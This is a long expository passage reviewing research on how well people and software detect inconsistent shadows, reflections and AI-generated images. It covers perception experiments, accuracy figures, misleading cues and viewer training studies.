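A simple test of whether ClueAegis uses the tool's output would be to give the model the shadow map of a different picture. If its verdict stayed the same, its description of the shadows could hardly be the reason for that verdict.

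A safer design would base the verdict on the linear program instead of the language model. Software would find the shadows and propose matches, and the linear program would test whether they conflict. The explanation would be faithful by construction, because the verdict would be the contradiction between the shadows. Matching would remain the step most likely to go wrong, but a person would need to confirm only the few conflicting shadows that the program picks out, which should take far less time than marking the whole picture.

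## Whether people notice physical errors

Vision scientists have shown people pictures that contain a single physical error of known size. Participants noticed blatant mistakes but often missed large conflicts between separate parts of a scene. Even if software can't yet be trusted to judge shadows and reflections, careful viewers may not be a good substitute.

### One cube in the wrong light

Early experiments suggested that people are very good at this. In a group of identical objects that all face the same way, viewers can spot one lit from a different direction in about a tenth of a second. Ostrovsky, Cavanagh and Sinha (2001), in *Perceiving Illumination Inconsistencies in Scenes*, suspected that these viewers were only matching patterns, since the odd object in such a display also looks different as a flat shape. (The journal *Perception* published a version of the work in 2005.)

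Researchers showed people displays of 4, 9 or 12 cubes. In half of the displays, the light on one cube came at a right angle to the light on the others, and viewers had to say whether one cube was lit differently. When all the cubes faced the same way, people detected about 90% of the inconsistent displays after only 120 milliseconds. When the researchers turned each cube to a random angle, accuracy averaged 65% at best, compared with 50% for guessing. Without a time limit, people took longer over displays with more cubes but became no more accurate. They had no such trouble finding a cube that differed in shape or in the colour of its light.

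Ostrovsky and colleagues then edited photographs of real scenes to create conflicts in light direction that averaged 90°. Viewers saw an edited and an unedited scene one after the other and had to pick the inconsistent one. With one second per picture, they did not do significantly better than guessing. With five seconds they were right 70% of the time, but the longer viewing times came in later blocks, so practice may explain part of the improvement. In preliminary tests, people who were asked to pick the doctored picture, with no mention of lighting, performed at chance even with five seconds.

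Tan, Lalonde and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Perception of Lighting Inconsistencies in Composite Outdoor Scenes* that people do not always notice when an object pasted into a photograph is lit differently from the rest of the scene, and that doctored pictures often succeed for this reason.

### How far a shadow can turn

In 2010, Farid and Mary Bravo varied how much the shadows conflicted in computer-generated scenes of simple geometric objects. When shadows ran in opposite directions, viewers identified the impossible scenes with nearly 100% accuracy. When the shadows came from two light positions on the same side of the room, accuracy was close to chance. According to Farid, most people can tell at once that the sun is to the right of a scene, but they hesitate when asked for its exact position and are still inaccurate. In the DALL·E 2 perspective paper, he notes that people are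 also poor at judging reflections, perspective distortion and the position of the viewer.

*Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (Nightingale, Wade and Watson, 2017) tested people on ordinary photographs. According to Live Science's *Duped by Photoshop*, people judged about 60% of the photographs with an altered shadow to be fake, but they correctly identified what was wrong less than 40% of the time. Sensing an error without being able to identify it would be of little use to an expert witness.

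The same psychologists later helped run seven online experiments with rendered city streets. In the first, 102 people each viewed four scenes and judged whether a lamppost's shadow was consistent with the other shadows. In half of the scenes, the researchers had replaced the correct shadow with one cast by a light 800 metres further left or right. They pointed out the lamppost in advance, told participants to assume a single light and set no time limit.

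Participants accepted 75% of the correct shadows but recognised only 46% of the false ones. Their overall accuracy was 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. A verdict of "inconsistent" therefore multiplies the odds that a shadow is false by only about 1.8 (46% divided by the 25% of correct shadows that participants rejected). Accuracy increased with the angle between the false shadow and the correct one in the picture, but did not depend on how far the line from the shadow through the lamppost missed the light, which is what matters in the shadow test. Participants probably judged how the shadow looked instead of working out where the light was.

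In the second experiment, 109 people turned the shadow around the foot of the lamppost until it looked right. Only 7% of the shadows ended up within 1° of the correct direction, 51% were within 10° and 95% within 40°. The share within 5° ranged from 15% in the hardest scene to 50% in the easiest, so there is no single angle at which a shadow starts to look wrong. Lopez-Moreno (2010) lists factors that affect whether people detect a lighting error, including the object's material and texture, the position of the lights and the viewer's training.

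### What people expect a mirror to show

The last three experiments tested reflections. Each scene contained a street sign beside a reflective building front, along with other objects and their reflections. In the false versions, the sign's reflection came from a rendering in which the sign stood 7 or 10 metres nearer or further away. The table gives the average angle between the vanishing point implied by the false reflection and the one implied by the other reflections.

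| People | Sign moved by | Average angle | Correct reflections accepted | False reflections recognised | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 7 m | 1.0° | 42% | 58% | 50% |
| 120 | 7 m | 2.4° | 68% | 55% | 62% |
| 97 | 10 m | 3.5° | 72% | 75% | 73% |

Guessing would again give 50%, so the first group could not distinguish the two kinds of reflection. But an error of 1° moves the end of a 300-pixel line by about five pixels, which an examiner could measure if the matching points were clear.

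The first group also saw the scenes from a different camera position, with the vanishing point further outside the picture, so the angle was not the only difference. But in the combined data, people answered correctly more often when the angle was larger, but not when the vanishing point was nearer. This suggests that they were not extending lines to a vanishing point in their heads.

People also make mistakes about mirrors when there is no picture to judge. In 2002, Croucher, Bertamini and Hecht showed people a plan of a room with a mirror on one wall and a character walking parallel to that wall. Participants had to mark where the character would first see their own reflection. The correct answer is the near edge of the mirror, because a mirror image lies directly opposite the object. Participants consistently marked an earlier point.

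News outlets can miss physical errors in forged images. After the November 2015 attacks in Paris, a doctored mirror selfie of an innocent man circulated as a picture of one of the attackers and fooled many major outlets. The man had stood directly facing the mirror, so the reflection should have shown a camera, but the forgers had replaced the tablet he was using to take the picture with a Qur'an.

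### Why vision tolerates these errors

People can estimate the direction of the light from the shading in one part of a scene. Ostrovsky and colleagues conclude that the visual system does not check whether the estimates from different parts agree. They suggest that it never needed to, because humans evolved under a single sun, which kept the lighting consistent. They doubt that viewers are assuming several lamps, because people also miss conflicts in sunlit landscapes, where the obvious assumption is a single light source.

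Shadows are still useful as rough hints. A shadow that meets the foot of a post suggests that the post is standing on the ground, and a gap suggests that it is floating. Once the viewer has this information, the shadow matters little. Rensink and Cavanagh (2004) add that it could even be harmful, because a viewer could mistake the edge of a shadow for the edge of an object. Reflections probably work similarly. A bright patch on a floor suggests that the floor is polished, even if the patch is in the wrong place.

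One likely reason people miss perspective errors is that they rarely look at pictures from the correct position. A photograph seen from 30° to one side appears about 13% narrower, and none of its angles match what the camera recorded. If such distortions bothered people, most pictures on walls and screens would look wrong to them.

Painters relied on this tolerance long before photography. Cavanagh (2005) discusses Fra Carnevale's *The Birth of the Virgin*, from 1467, in which the perspective is consistent but the lighting is not. Viewers do not find the lighting jarring, even though the people in the foreground cast deep shadows, those on the plaza behind them cast none, and the shadows on one wall of an alcove rise.

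Faces seem to be an exception. In preliminary tests by Ostrovsky and colleagues, people needed only about 300 milliseconds to tell whether the light on a face was inconsistent, and nearly twice as long when the face was upside down. Familiarity with upright faces probably helps. People might therefore spot inconsistent light on a single face, but not a mismatch between two faces that are each lit consistently from different directions.

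### Which errors stand out

*Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) has the most detailed recent data. In rendered scenes with two objects just above a floor, Fukiage flipped the floor left to right, so that each object received the other's shadow or reflection. In another set, Fukiage flipped the middle one of three objects, which reversed its shading. People rated how natural each picture looked on a five-point scale, with no time limit and with instructions on what to examine.

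On Fukiage's standardised scale, 0 means the change made no difference to the ratings. Swapping the shadows of two teapots facing different directions scored 1.46, because the spout was visibly in the wrong place. The same swap with a knotted ring scored about 0. Hard-edged shadows scored 1.73 on average and soft ones 0.40. Reversed shading was obvious on a ball (1.81) but almost invisible on the knot (0.01). However, people objected to even a small difference in hue between an object and its reflection.

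The average for light direction overstates how well people did. Of 52 raters, Fukiage excluded 36 because their ratings agreed too little with the others'. The excluded raters scored the correct pictures only 0.05 points higher than the altered ones, compared with 1.00 for the 16 who remained. Across all 52, the difference would be roughly 0.34 points. Some of the excluded raters may have been careless, but the same screening removed only about a fifth of the people who judged shadows or reflections, so most people probably found light direction very hard to judge.

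Fukiage also ran the pictures through 25 open image and video generators. The test added noise to each picture and measured how well the generator could predict the original, so a larger error meant that the picture fitted less well with what the generator had learned. For the generators that agreed best with people, the error rose clearly for the misplaced teapot shadow and hardly at all for the knot. Training therefore seems to penalise some of the same errors that people notice. If this also holds when generators make pictures, the errors that survive will tend to be those that viewers overlook. (Colour was again different, since the generators hardly reacted to small mismatches in hue.)

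### Tests on generated images

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured how well unaided viewers notice a geometric error of known size in a generated image. In the user study for *ControlVP*, 20 people judged corrections to 36 generated images with vanishing points more than 3° off target. But the screen showed them where the corrections belonged, so the study did not test whether they would have noticed the errors on their own.

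Kamali and colleagues had far more data, with 539,749 responses from 37,568 people in the main phase of their 2024 experiment. Some of their images contained inconsistent shadows, but those images could also contain a distorted hand or unreadable text, so a correct answer does not show that the person noticed the shadows. Comments have a similar limitation. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, people who explained why an image looked AI-generated often mentioned lighting, but nobody had measured whether the lighting was wrong.

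The closest test may be the 3DLP comparison described earlier, in which people preferred the more accurately lit of two edits 70% of the time. However, they saw both versions together, while someone who comes across a fake online sees only one.

It is therefore uncertain how well the older results apply to current generators. The experiments used rendered scenes or edited photographs, and often only a few of them. Generated images may contain cruder errors, such as a shadow detached from its object, which people would notice more often. That would fit the high scores of the three people in the study by Esfahani and colleagues, where some of the faults were similarly crude. But most participants in these experiments knew what kind of error to look for, and some knew exactly where to look, while a person scrolling through a news feed knows neither.

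### Measuring instead of looking

The most important difference between the participants and an examiner is that none of the participants had drawing tools. In the seven online experiments, they spent an average of 17 to 57 seconds on each image, much longer than most people spend on a picture online. Even so, about half of the shadows they placed were more than 10° off, whereas the examiner in the 3DLP example could measure a shadow's direction to within about 0.4°. Drawing lines helps because it turns a judgement about a whole scene into a few small tasks that people do well, such as finding the corner of a box and seeing whether two lines cross.

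Advice to "check the shadows" can therefore help people catch a missing shadow or one that points the opposite way from its neighbours. It is much less useful for confirming that a picture is real. In the first lamppost experiment, people accepted 54% of the false shadows and 75% of the correct ones, so judging a shadow "consistent" lowered the odds that it was false by only about 30%.

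## What people go by when they judge images

People overlook most errors in shadows and reflections, yet they usually do better than guessing at telling whether an image is real. Average scores in recent studies range from 54% to 85%. Most viewers must therefore be using cues other than physics, such as skin texture, strange hands or a general impression that a picture looks too polished. These cues help with some images but mislead viewers about others.

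### How often people are right

*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed an online quiz that Microsoft ran to raise awareness of AI images. In one week of August 2024, about 12,500 people made roughly 287,000 judgements. The quiz drew on 350 photographs and about 700 images from DALL·E 3, Midjourney v6 and other diffusion models, plus some GAN faces. People were right 62% of the time. Because two-thirds of the images were AI-generated, someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 68%. Still, players could tell the two kinds apart a little, as they recognised 63% of the generated images and about 60% of the photographs.

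Kamali and colleagues collected 749,828 responses from 50,444 visitors to a public website in 2024. In the main phase, people correctly identified 76% of the generated images and 74% of the photographs. These averages exclude 72 images that more than 90% of people judged correctly, so visitors' overall accuracy was somewhat higher.

*What you see is not what you get anymore*, a study from Osnabrück University, used images of landscapes, buildings and interiors without people. In April 2025, 104 German-speaking adults each judged 25 photographs and 25 generated images, five from each of five generators. They were right 63.7% of the time across both kinds of image, although the abstract gives this as the figure for AI images.

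The lowest score comes from *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), in which 165 people judged pictures of men and women, some made by Midjourney v7, and were right 54% of the time.

At the other extreme, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found an average of 85%. Their participants judged portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 alongside photographs from Flickr. The table uses the slightly larger sample of 1,667 adults from the later re-analysis by Kim and colleagues.

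| Images | Overall accuracy | Generated images recognised | Photographs mistaken for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed subjects (Microsoft) | 62% | 63% | about 40% |
| People, alone and in groups (Kamali) | about 75% | 76% | 26% |
| Scenes without people (Osnabrück) | 63.7% | 68% | 41% |
| Men and women, Midjourney v7 (Pavão) | 54% | 52% | 44% |
| Portraits, ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 (Kim) | 85% | 85% | 14% |

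### Why the figures differ

The figures follow no trend over time, because the lowest and highest both come from 2025 generators. One large difference between the studies is how the researchers chose the images. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most convincing results, reasoning that people who post fakes do the same.

Kamali and colleagues measured the effect of such selection by generating 482 new images from the prompts for 39 of their hand-picked ones and keeping every result. The hand-picked images were harder to recognise as AI-generated than 84% of the new ones. For hand-picked images that people had recognised only 30% to 50% of the time, accuracy was 31 percentage points higher on the unselected versions. Part of that gap would have appeared anyway, because an unusually deceptive image is partly the result of chance, and other images from the same prompt will tend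 to be less deceptive.

The generator matters too. In the Osnabrück study, the same people recognised 87% of the images from Kolors but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev. The study used only five images per generator, so this gap reflects those particular pictures as much as the software. The images varied so much in difficulty that the researchers calculated their 5,200 judgements to contain about as much information as 197 independent ones. Still, a forger needs only one convincing picture, and FLUX.1-dev evidently produced several.

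The effect of an image's subject is less clear. Microsoft's players did best with people and worst with landscapes. Kamali and colleagues, who used only pictures of people, conclude that more complex scenes are easier to judge because more can go wrong in them. Their averages give this limited support. Participants recognised 72.7% of generated portraits, 77.2% of full-length figures and 76.2% of posed groups, but only 73.4% of candid groups, which were the most complex scenes. However, portraits were more often among the hardest images, with 16% of generated portraits in the most deceptive tenth of the collection, compared with 3% of posed groups.

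The effect of viewing time is better established, because Kamali and colleagues assigned it at random. People recognised 72% of the generated images with one second of viewing, 77% with five seconds and 82% with twenty. For photographs, accuracy stopped improving at five seconds, also at 77%. That makes sense if people use the extra time to look for flaws, because photographs usually have none. Extra time helped most with functional flaws, such as slack guitar strings. Pavão's participants also did better when they took longer, but they chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have been more careful.

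Viewers differ too, so no single percentage describes how well people recognise AI images. In the data from Kim and colleagues, people in their sixties averaged 65.9%, more than 20 percentage points below people in their twenties. Everyone in that study had practised on four portraits and learned the answers before the test.

### What people say gave an image away

Researchers have often asked participants for their reasons. Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring surveyed 496 people in May 2019 for *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios* (2020). They showed participants photographs of real faces and faces made by StyleGAN, then asked an open question about what had influenced their judgements. Blur was the most common answer (40.1%), ahead of artefacts (27.4%) and the background (26.6%). Only 9.3% mentioned lighting or shadows.

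Participants in more recent studies often complain of the opposite, that generated images look too perfect. In *Detecting Midjourney-Generated Images*, de Winter, Pfeifer and colleagues (2025) asked 255 engineering students how they had told real images from generated ones, and 91 gave answers categorised as "too perfect" or free of imperfections. The Osnabrück participants wrote similar comments about FLUX.1-dev, including "lines that are too perfect" and "everything perfectly aligned". In *AI-Generated Images* (Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues, 2026), a lack of imperfections was one of 12 categories of explanation. But Poletti and colleagues had told their 100 participants that every image was fake, so the answers show only what people associate with AI and can't show what helps them recognise it.

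When people call an image "too smooth", they usually mean that skin or walls lack fine texture, but a picture with smooth skin can still have very sharp edges. De Winter and colleagues put smoothness and blur in the same category as perfection. Separating crispness (sharp edges and visible fine detail) from polish (flattering light, clean surfaces and tidy composition) is clearer.

People may not know what influenced their judgments. Of the 255 students, 135 mentioned lighting, reflections or shadows, which viewers judge poorly in controlled tests. People evidently look at faces and hands first. On Kamali and colleagues' website, 61% of the comments concerned anatomy and 21% concerned functional flaws, although the researchers had found functional flaws at least as often as anatomical ones when they annotated the harder images.

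Kim and colleagues checked which of the reasons people gave for their judgments were associated with higher accuracy. On a checklist, 68.6% of participants ticked a painting-like appearance, the most popular reason, and 65.3% ticked texture, the second most popular. After adjusting for age, sex, device and the other answers, only texture predicted higher accuracy, by 3.8 percentage points. People who said they had used the eyes in the image as a clue did worse than others, even though an examiner can learn a good deal from reflections in them.

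In the first analysis of these data, Kim and Kim attributed a 2.4-point benefit to the painting-like look among people who took the test on a phone. The re-analysis excluded answers affected by a fault in the checklist and found no reliable benefit.

### Using a cue that carries no information

A cue is a feature that people go by when they judge whether an image is AI-generated. Cue use is how strongly their judgments follow the feature, and cue validity is how well the feature separates generated images from photographs. Cue use can be high even when cue validity is zero, for example if people call every picture with a dramatic sky AI-generated but such skies are equally common in both kinds of image.

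De Winter and colleagues tested a cue of this sort directly. On each trial, students had five seconds to pick which of two images was generated and which was a photograph. The pictures showed ordinary or futuristic cars and buildings. When the generated image was futuristic and the photograph ordinary, the students were right 91% of the time. When the photograph was futuristic and the generated image ordinary, they were right only 55% of the time and took about half a second longer.

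In these mixed pairs, the futuristic picture was the generated one exactly half the time, so its look didn't help identify which picture was generated. The students still picked the futuristic picture in about two-thirds of the pairs, even though the screen told them after every trial whether they had been right.

Accuracy was 71% when both pictures in a pair were futuristic, slightly lower than the 76% when both were ordinary. This counts against the explanation that Midjourney simply draws futuristic objects badly. Still, the researchers compared different pictures instead of changing one feature of the same picture, and accuracy varied widely from pair to pair. They suggest that futuristic designs resemble people's idea of an AI image partly because of their perfect surfaces and staged lighting. If so, people in the experiment were reacting to polish as well as novelty.

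### Evidence on crispness and polish

The evidence that people go by crispness is less direct. Hulzebosch and colleagues showed each participant faces at three sizes, with the size of each face chosen at random. As the images shrank from 1024 to 256 pixels across, the share of generated faces that people identified correctly fell from 76.5% to 54.0%, while the share for photographs fell only from 78.0% to 71.6%.

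People called fewer of the generated faces fake when the images were small, but they also accepted fewer of the photographs as real. If they had simply treated either missing detail or crispness as a sign of AI, shrinking the images would have shifted their verdicts on both kinds in the same direction. The small versions probably hid flaws that people could see at full size. The scoring adds some uncertainty, because the researchers counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Shrinking a picture is also different from blurring it, since a small picture can still look sharp on a screen. A stricter test would blur or sharpen the same photographs and generated images by fixed amounts, keep their size constant and count how often people changed their verdict to "AI".

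Roca and colleagues compared the 10% of their generated images that people recognised most often with the 10% that people recognised least often. The easily recognised images scored higher on every measure of image quality except dynamic range, but the researchers doubt whether the differences were large enough to see. The two groups may also have differed in other ways. For instance, the easily recognised images may have come from generators with a familiar style.

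*RAISE* (2025) similarly reports that simple measurements of colour, contrast, texture and frequency predict reasonably well how people rate an image's realism. The ratings therefore depend partly on these surface qualities, or on something that tends to accompany them.

Of the roughly one thousand images in Microsoft's quiz, only three had a success rate below 20%, and all three were real photographs. The one with the lowest rate, which just 12.6% of players judged correctly, shows American troops in Afghanistan in unusual light, with a helicopter's rotor blades frozen by a fast shutter. Roca and colleagues note that these photographs look like AI images. The most deceptive generated images were realistic but unprofessional. Players also recognised fewer than half of the GAN faces as AI-generated. These faces resemble amateur photographs because GANs were trained on such photographs.

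This is fairly good evidence that people treat polish as a sign of AI, but there is much less evidence that crispness has an effect of its own.

### When generators stop looking polished

A rule for spotting AI images can fail when the images change, even if people apply it the same way. Suppose 80% of AI images and 60% of photographs are crisp, and a viewer calls every crisp image AI and every soft one real. Out of 100 images of each kind, the viewer is right about 80 AI images and 40 photographs, or 60% of the total. If developers then soften the output so that only 50% of AI images are crisp, the viewer is right about 50 AI images and the same 40 photographs, or 45% of the total, which is worse than guessing at random.

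Most people follow a cue only some of the time. Let *a* be the share of crisp images that a viewer calls AI, and *b* the share of soft images that the viewer calls AI. Let *p* be the share of AI images that are crisp, and *q* the share of photographs that are. If the viewer has nothing else to go by and the two kinds are equally common, the accuracy is

½ + ½ (*a* − *b*)(*p* − *q*)

The first bracket is cue use and the second is cue validity. For a viewer who says "AI" to 70% of crisp images and 40% of soft ones, *a* − *b* is 0.3. Before the change, *p* − *q* is 0.2 and the viewer scores 53%. After the change, *p* − *q* is −0.1 and the score drops to 48.5%. Relying less on the cue reduces both the benefit while it works and the damage once it reverses.

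Softening the output does not change how viewers judge real photographs. The viewer with the strict rule labels 60 out of 100 of them as AI-generated both before and after the change.

The numbers are invented, but the change is easy to make. Kamali and colleagues used small add-on models to give people wrinkles and other imperfections and to produce "iPhone-style" pictures. In one Midjourney prompt, they asked for a grainy picture shot on Kodak film. The Osnabrück researchers ended some prompts with a camera-style file name, such as "IMG_87234.CR2". Roca and colleagues show Flux images that were prompted to look amateur, but they did not include them in the quiz.

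Roca and colleagues attribute the usual polish of AI-generated images to training, because developers tune most diffusion models to produce images that people find attractive. Polish is therefore a default, and the models can also produce images without it. It will probably remain a useful cue for pictures made from a short prompt with no intent to deceive. But a forger who wants a picture to pass for a bystander's snapshot can ask the model for one, so the cue is weakest for the images where a mistake matters most.

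### Faces that look too real

PsyPost's *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI-generated, study finds* reports that men were more likely to judge a face real if they found it attractive. Women more often judged both very attractive and very unattractive faces to be real, and suspected those in between. So when people call a picture "too perfect," they seem to mean its finish, such as waxy skin or studio light, more than the beauty of the person in it.

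Faces can also mislead people more systematically. In 2023, Miller and colleagues reported that people judged some AI faces to be human more often than they did real faces, an effect known as AI hyperrealism. The effect was particularly clear for white faces. According to a summary in *Beauty Is Human* (2026), the AI faces looked real because of the same facial attributes that people took as signs of a real person.

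In the formula's terms, these participants used cues with negative validity, so guessing at random would have been more accurate than following the cues. The misreading also explains how people can do worse than chance. A person who sees no difference between two kinds of face scores about 50%, so scoring well below that requires detecting a difference and drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

Hyperrealism does not seem to be a general property of AI portraits. It was found with GAN faces, whereas participants in a study by Kim and colleagues recognised 80.4% of ChatGPT-4o portraits and 88.9% of Imagen 3 portraits as AI-generated. Those two generators may have had a recognisable finish that the GAN faces lacked.

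### Photographs mistaken for AI

People in these tests mistake real photographs for fakes about as often as they believe fakes, though discussions of AI images tend to concentrate on the second error. Pavão's participants rejected 44% of the photographs and accepted 48% of the generated images. *Seeing is not always believing* (2023) had already reported that people recognised only 66.9% of real photographs from the internet, so they wrongly suspected a third of them.

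The choice of photographs probably explains some of the variation. The Osnabrück study used photographs from Unsplash and Pixabay, two websites of carefully composed stock pictures, and people mistook 41% of them for AI. Kim and colleagues used portraits from Flickr, many of them ordinary snapshots, and the figure was 14%. If people take polish as a sign of AI, they should mistake stock pictures for AI more often than snapshots. The two studies also differ in subject, generators and participants, so this is only a plausible explanation.

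A false-alarm rate of 41% makes a verdict of "AI" weak evidence. It raises the odds that the image is AI-generated by a factor of only about 1.7 (68% divided by 41%), compared with about 6 in the portrait study. Where generated images are rare, even a fairly good viewer will be wrong about most of the images they suspect. If 5 of every 100 images in a news feed are generated, a reader who judges them as well as the Osnabrück participants did will correctly suspect three or four generated images and wrongly suspect about 39 photographs.

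People are probably less suspicious in everyday life than in a test that asks them to find fakes. Visitors to Kamali and colleagues' website called images fake 63% of the time at first, and this bias toward "fake" shrank after they had seen a few. Readers who are not thinking about AI may mistake fewer real images for fakes but miss more fakes.

But suspicion is easy to arouse, and people can exploit it. Kamali and colleagues mention a politician who publicly claimed that an authentic photograph of an opponent was AI-generated. Such a claim works if the audience finds it believable, and people who already doubt a quarter or more of real photographs may not take much convincing.

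### Confidence and accuracy

False alarms would do less harm if people knew when they were guessing. The Osnabrück participants rated their confidence in every answer from 0 to 100, but the ratings barely predicted which answers were correct (AUC 0.57, where 0.5 is chance).

For FLUX.1-dev the relation was reversed, with an AUC of 0.42. People recognised 29% of its images, compared with 87% for Kolors, but their average confidence was not much lower (65 compared with 71). When they were most confident about FLUX.1-dev images, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by almost 80 percentage points, so at most about one in five of those answers was right.

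The study also describes people as underconfident at the lower end of the scale, where they were right 53% to 60% of the time. This may be a result of the scale itself, which ran from "not confident at all" to "very confident". Someone guessing between two options could reasonably choose 0 and still be right half the time, but the researchers treated 0 as a prediction of certain failure. This objection does not affect the FLUX.1-dev result, which depends on answers people felt sure about.

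Kim and colleagues report a more encouraging result. People who rated their own ability higher tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.38 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The Osnabrück study hints at the same pattern, although the trend was not statistically significant. Participants who gave themselves the lowest competence rating averaged 27 correct answers out of 50, and those who gave themselves the highest averaged 34. These figures compare people with one another, so they don't show whether a particular person should trust a particular answer.

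Miller and colleagues found the opposite among people, according to *Beauty Is Human*. The participants who made the most mistakes were the most confident. This difference may arise because people probably feel sure when a cue is strong and clear, whether or not it is valid. When a portrait's texture differed from a photograph's, people who relied most on that cue would have been more confident and more accurate. The cues in the GAN faces were misleading, so people who relied on them would have made confident mistakes. None of these studies tested this explanation, but it also fits FLUX.1-dev. Its images had few of the flaws that people look for, so a viewer who checked carefully and found none had some reason to feel certain that the picture was real.

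## What training and forensic practice add to human judgement

Untrained viewers often do little better than guessing on AI-generated images, and worse than guessing on some faces. Several research groups have trained viewers in sessions of a few minutes to about an hour. Accuracy usually rose, but the gains were nearly always on images from the generators used in the training or others of the same period. Forensic examiners rely less on their eyes and more on measuring the picture, checking the file and tracing the source. This work takes much longer than it takes a false picture to spread.

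### Five minutes of practice with faces

In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested 664 people on faces from StyleGAN3, a GAN from 2021. Of these, 283 were super-recognisers, who score exceptionally well on tests of remembering and matching faces. Some participants received about five minutes of training before the test. They saw six generated faces, each with its flaw pointed out, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth. They then judged ten practice faces and learned after each one whether they had been right. Others took the test without training.

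In the first experiment, people judged one face at a time:

| Group | Generated faces recognised, untrained | Generated faces recognised, trained | False alarms, untrained | False alarms, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical viewers | 31% | 51% | about 46% | about 51% |
| Super-recognisers | 41% | 64% | about 37% | about 37% |

The false-alarm rates are estimates based on the average sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*), and average bias, *C* = −½[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)], that Gray and colleagues report. Here *h* is the share of generated faces that people recognise as generated, *f* is the false-alarm rate, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. These give *z*(*f*) = −*d′*/2 − *C*. For trained typical viewers, *d′* averaged −0.066 and *C* averaged −0.004, so *z*(*f*) is 0.037 and *f* is about 51%.

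After training, typical viewers caught more generated faces but also rejected slightly more real ones, and their verdict of "fake" was no evidence that a face was generated. Even that was an improvement, because untrained viewers had judged generated faces to be real more often than real ones. Training helped super-recognisers more, because they caught more fakes while rejecting about as many real faces as before. Once trained, they called 64% of generated faces and 37% of real faces fake, so that verdict from them multiplies the odds that a face is generated by about 1.7.

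In a second experiment, people saw a real and a generated face side by side and had to pick the generated one. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Training was associated with a rise in accuracy from 42% to 48% among typical viewers and from 54% to 64% among super-recognisers.

Super-recognisers benefited from learning about flaws as much as everyone else did. Gray and colleagues take this as a sign that their natural advantage comes from something other than spotting flaws.

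### Learning to recognise an average face

In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues identified a likely source of that advantage. They screened out images with obvious flaws, then tested 36 super-recognisers and 89 motivated volunteers on 200 faces, half of them generated. The super-recognisers were right 57.3% of the time and the volunteers 50.7% (Dolan, 2026, *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*). Dunn describes the super-recognisers as better "only by a slim margin" (Gilbert, 2026, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*).

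The generated faces were unusually average, with symmetrical features and ordinary proportions. Face-recognition networks also placed them closer to the centre of the range of human faces than the real ones. Super-recognisers were more likely to suspect faces near that centre, but the volunteers did not use this clue. Pooling the answers of eight super-recognisers improved accuracy, but pooling the answers of eight volunteers did not. Pooling cancels out random mistakes, so it can only help if the individuals have noticed something useful.

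A university press release by Gilbert in February 2026 suggested that this skill would be hard to teach. Five months later, a team that included Dunn announced that it had taught the skill. *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team trained 45 people at the Australian National University to pay attention to overall impressions of a face instead of flaws.

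During about an hour of training, participants rated around 100 faces for distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. The researchers told them which faces were generated but not how the ratings should differ, so they had to learn this from the examples. In one test with new faces, participants picked the generated face out of three. Dawel, Mah and colleagues report in *People can learn to spot AI faces* that average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, compared with 33% for guessing. Every participant improved. A separate group that took the test twice without training helped to rule out practice as the explanation, and the researchers obtained similar results in Canada and online.

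This is the largest gain in any of these studies, but a viewer who knows that exactly one of three faces is generated has an easier task than someone judging a single profile picture. If people's impressions of real and generated faces followed bell curves of equal width, a score of 80% on the three-face test would correspond to about 80% accuracy on single faces, with 20% of real faces mistaken for generated ones. A viewer who wanted to make that mistake on only 2% of real faces would then catch about a third of the fakes.

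The method also depends on generated faces being more average than real ones. A forger can ask a current generator for a lopsided, expressive or weathered face, and viewers trained to distrust symmetry might trust it more. ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) says the team still has to find out whether the training works on faces from other generators.

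### Training on whole scenes

Portraits contain little of what a geometric test needs. Two studies have tested training on more varied images, and the training in both covered physical errors among other topics.

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five kinds of instruction with no instruction. The researchers recruited 1,200 Americans and analysed the answers of 1,112. One group read five short hints about anatomy, excessive polish, objects that could not work, cultural mistakes, and violations of physics such as wrong shadows, reflections and perspective. Another group read the same hints with an example picture for each. The physics picture showed a man brushing his teeth whose mirror image held the toothbrush in the wrong hand. Three other groups played a game of finding errors, practised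 with feedback, or read about how generators work.

People without instruction recognised 61.3% of the generated images. Written hints raised this to 68.8%, and hints with pictures raised it to 74.3%. The other methods brought no statistically significant improvement.

The data do not establish Geissler and colleagues' conclusion that their training maintained trust in real images. People called 16% of real images fake without instruction and 20% after the illustrated hints, and the uncertainty range for this change ran from a drop of about one percentage point to a rise of about nine. On these averages, a verdict of "fake" was about as informative with the training as without it. It multiplied the odds that an image was fake by 3.8 without instruction (61.3% divided by 16%) and by 3.7 after the hints (74.3% divided by 20%). A verdict of "real" became more informative, because people missed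 fewer fakes.

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, trained 32 analysts working for the US government. Before training, they did about as well as the public had on similar images. In a half-hour presentation, an expert explained the same five categories of error using 50 generated images and seven photographs. The photographs contained ordinary flaws, such as compression damage, to teach the analysts that a flaw does not prove an image is AI-generated.

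The analysts judged 40 images before the presentation and 40 afterwards. The researchers divided the images into two sets, A and B. One group of analysts saw set A first and the other saw set B first, so both untrained and trained analysts judged each set.

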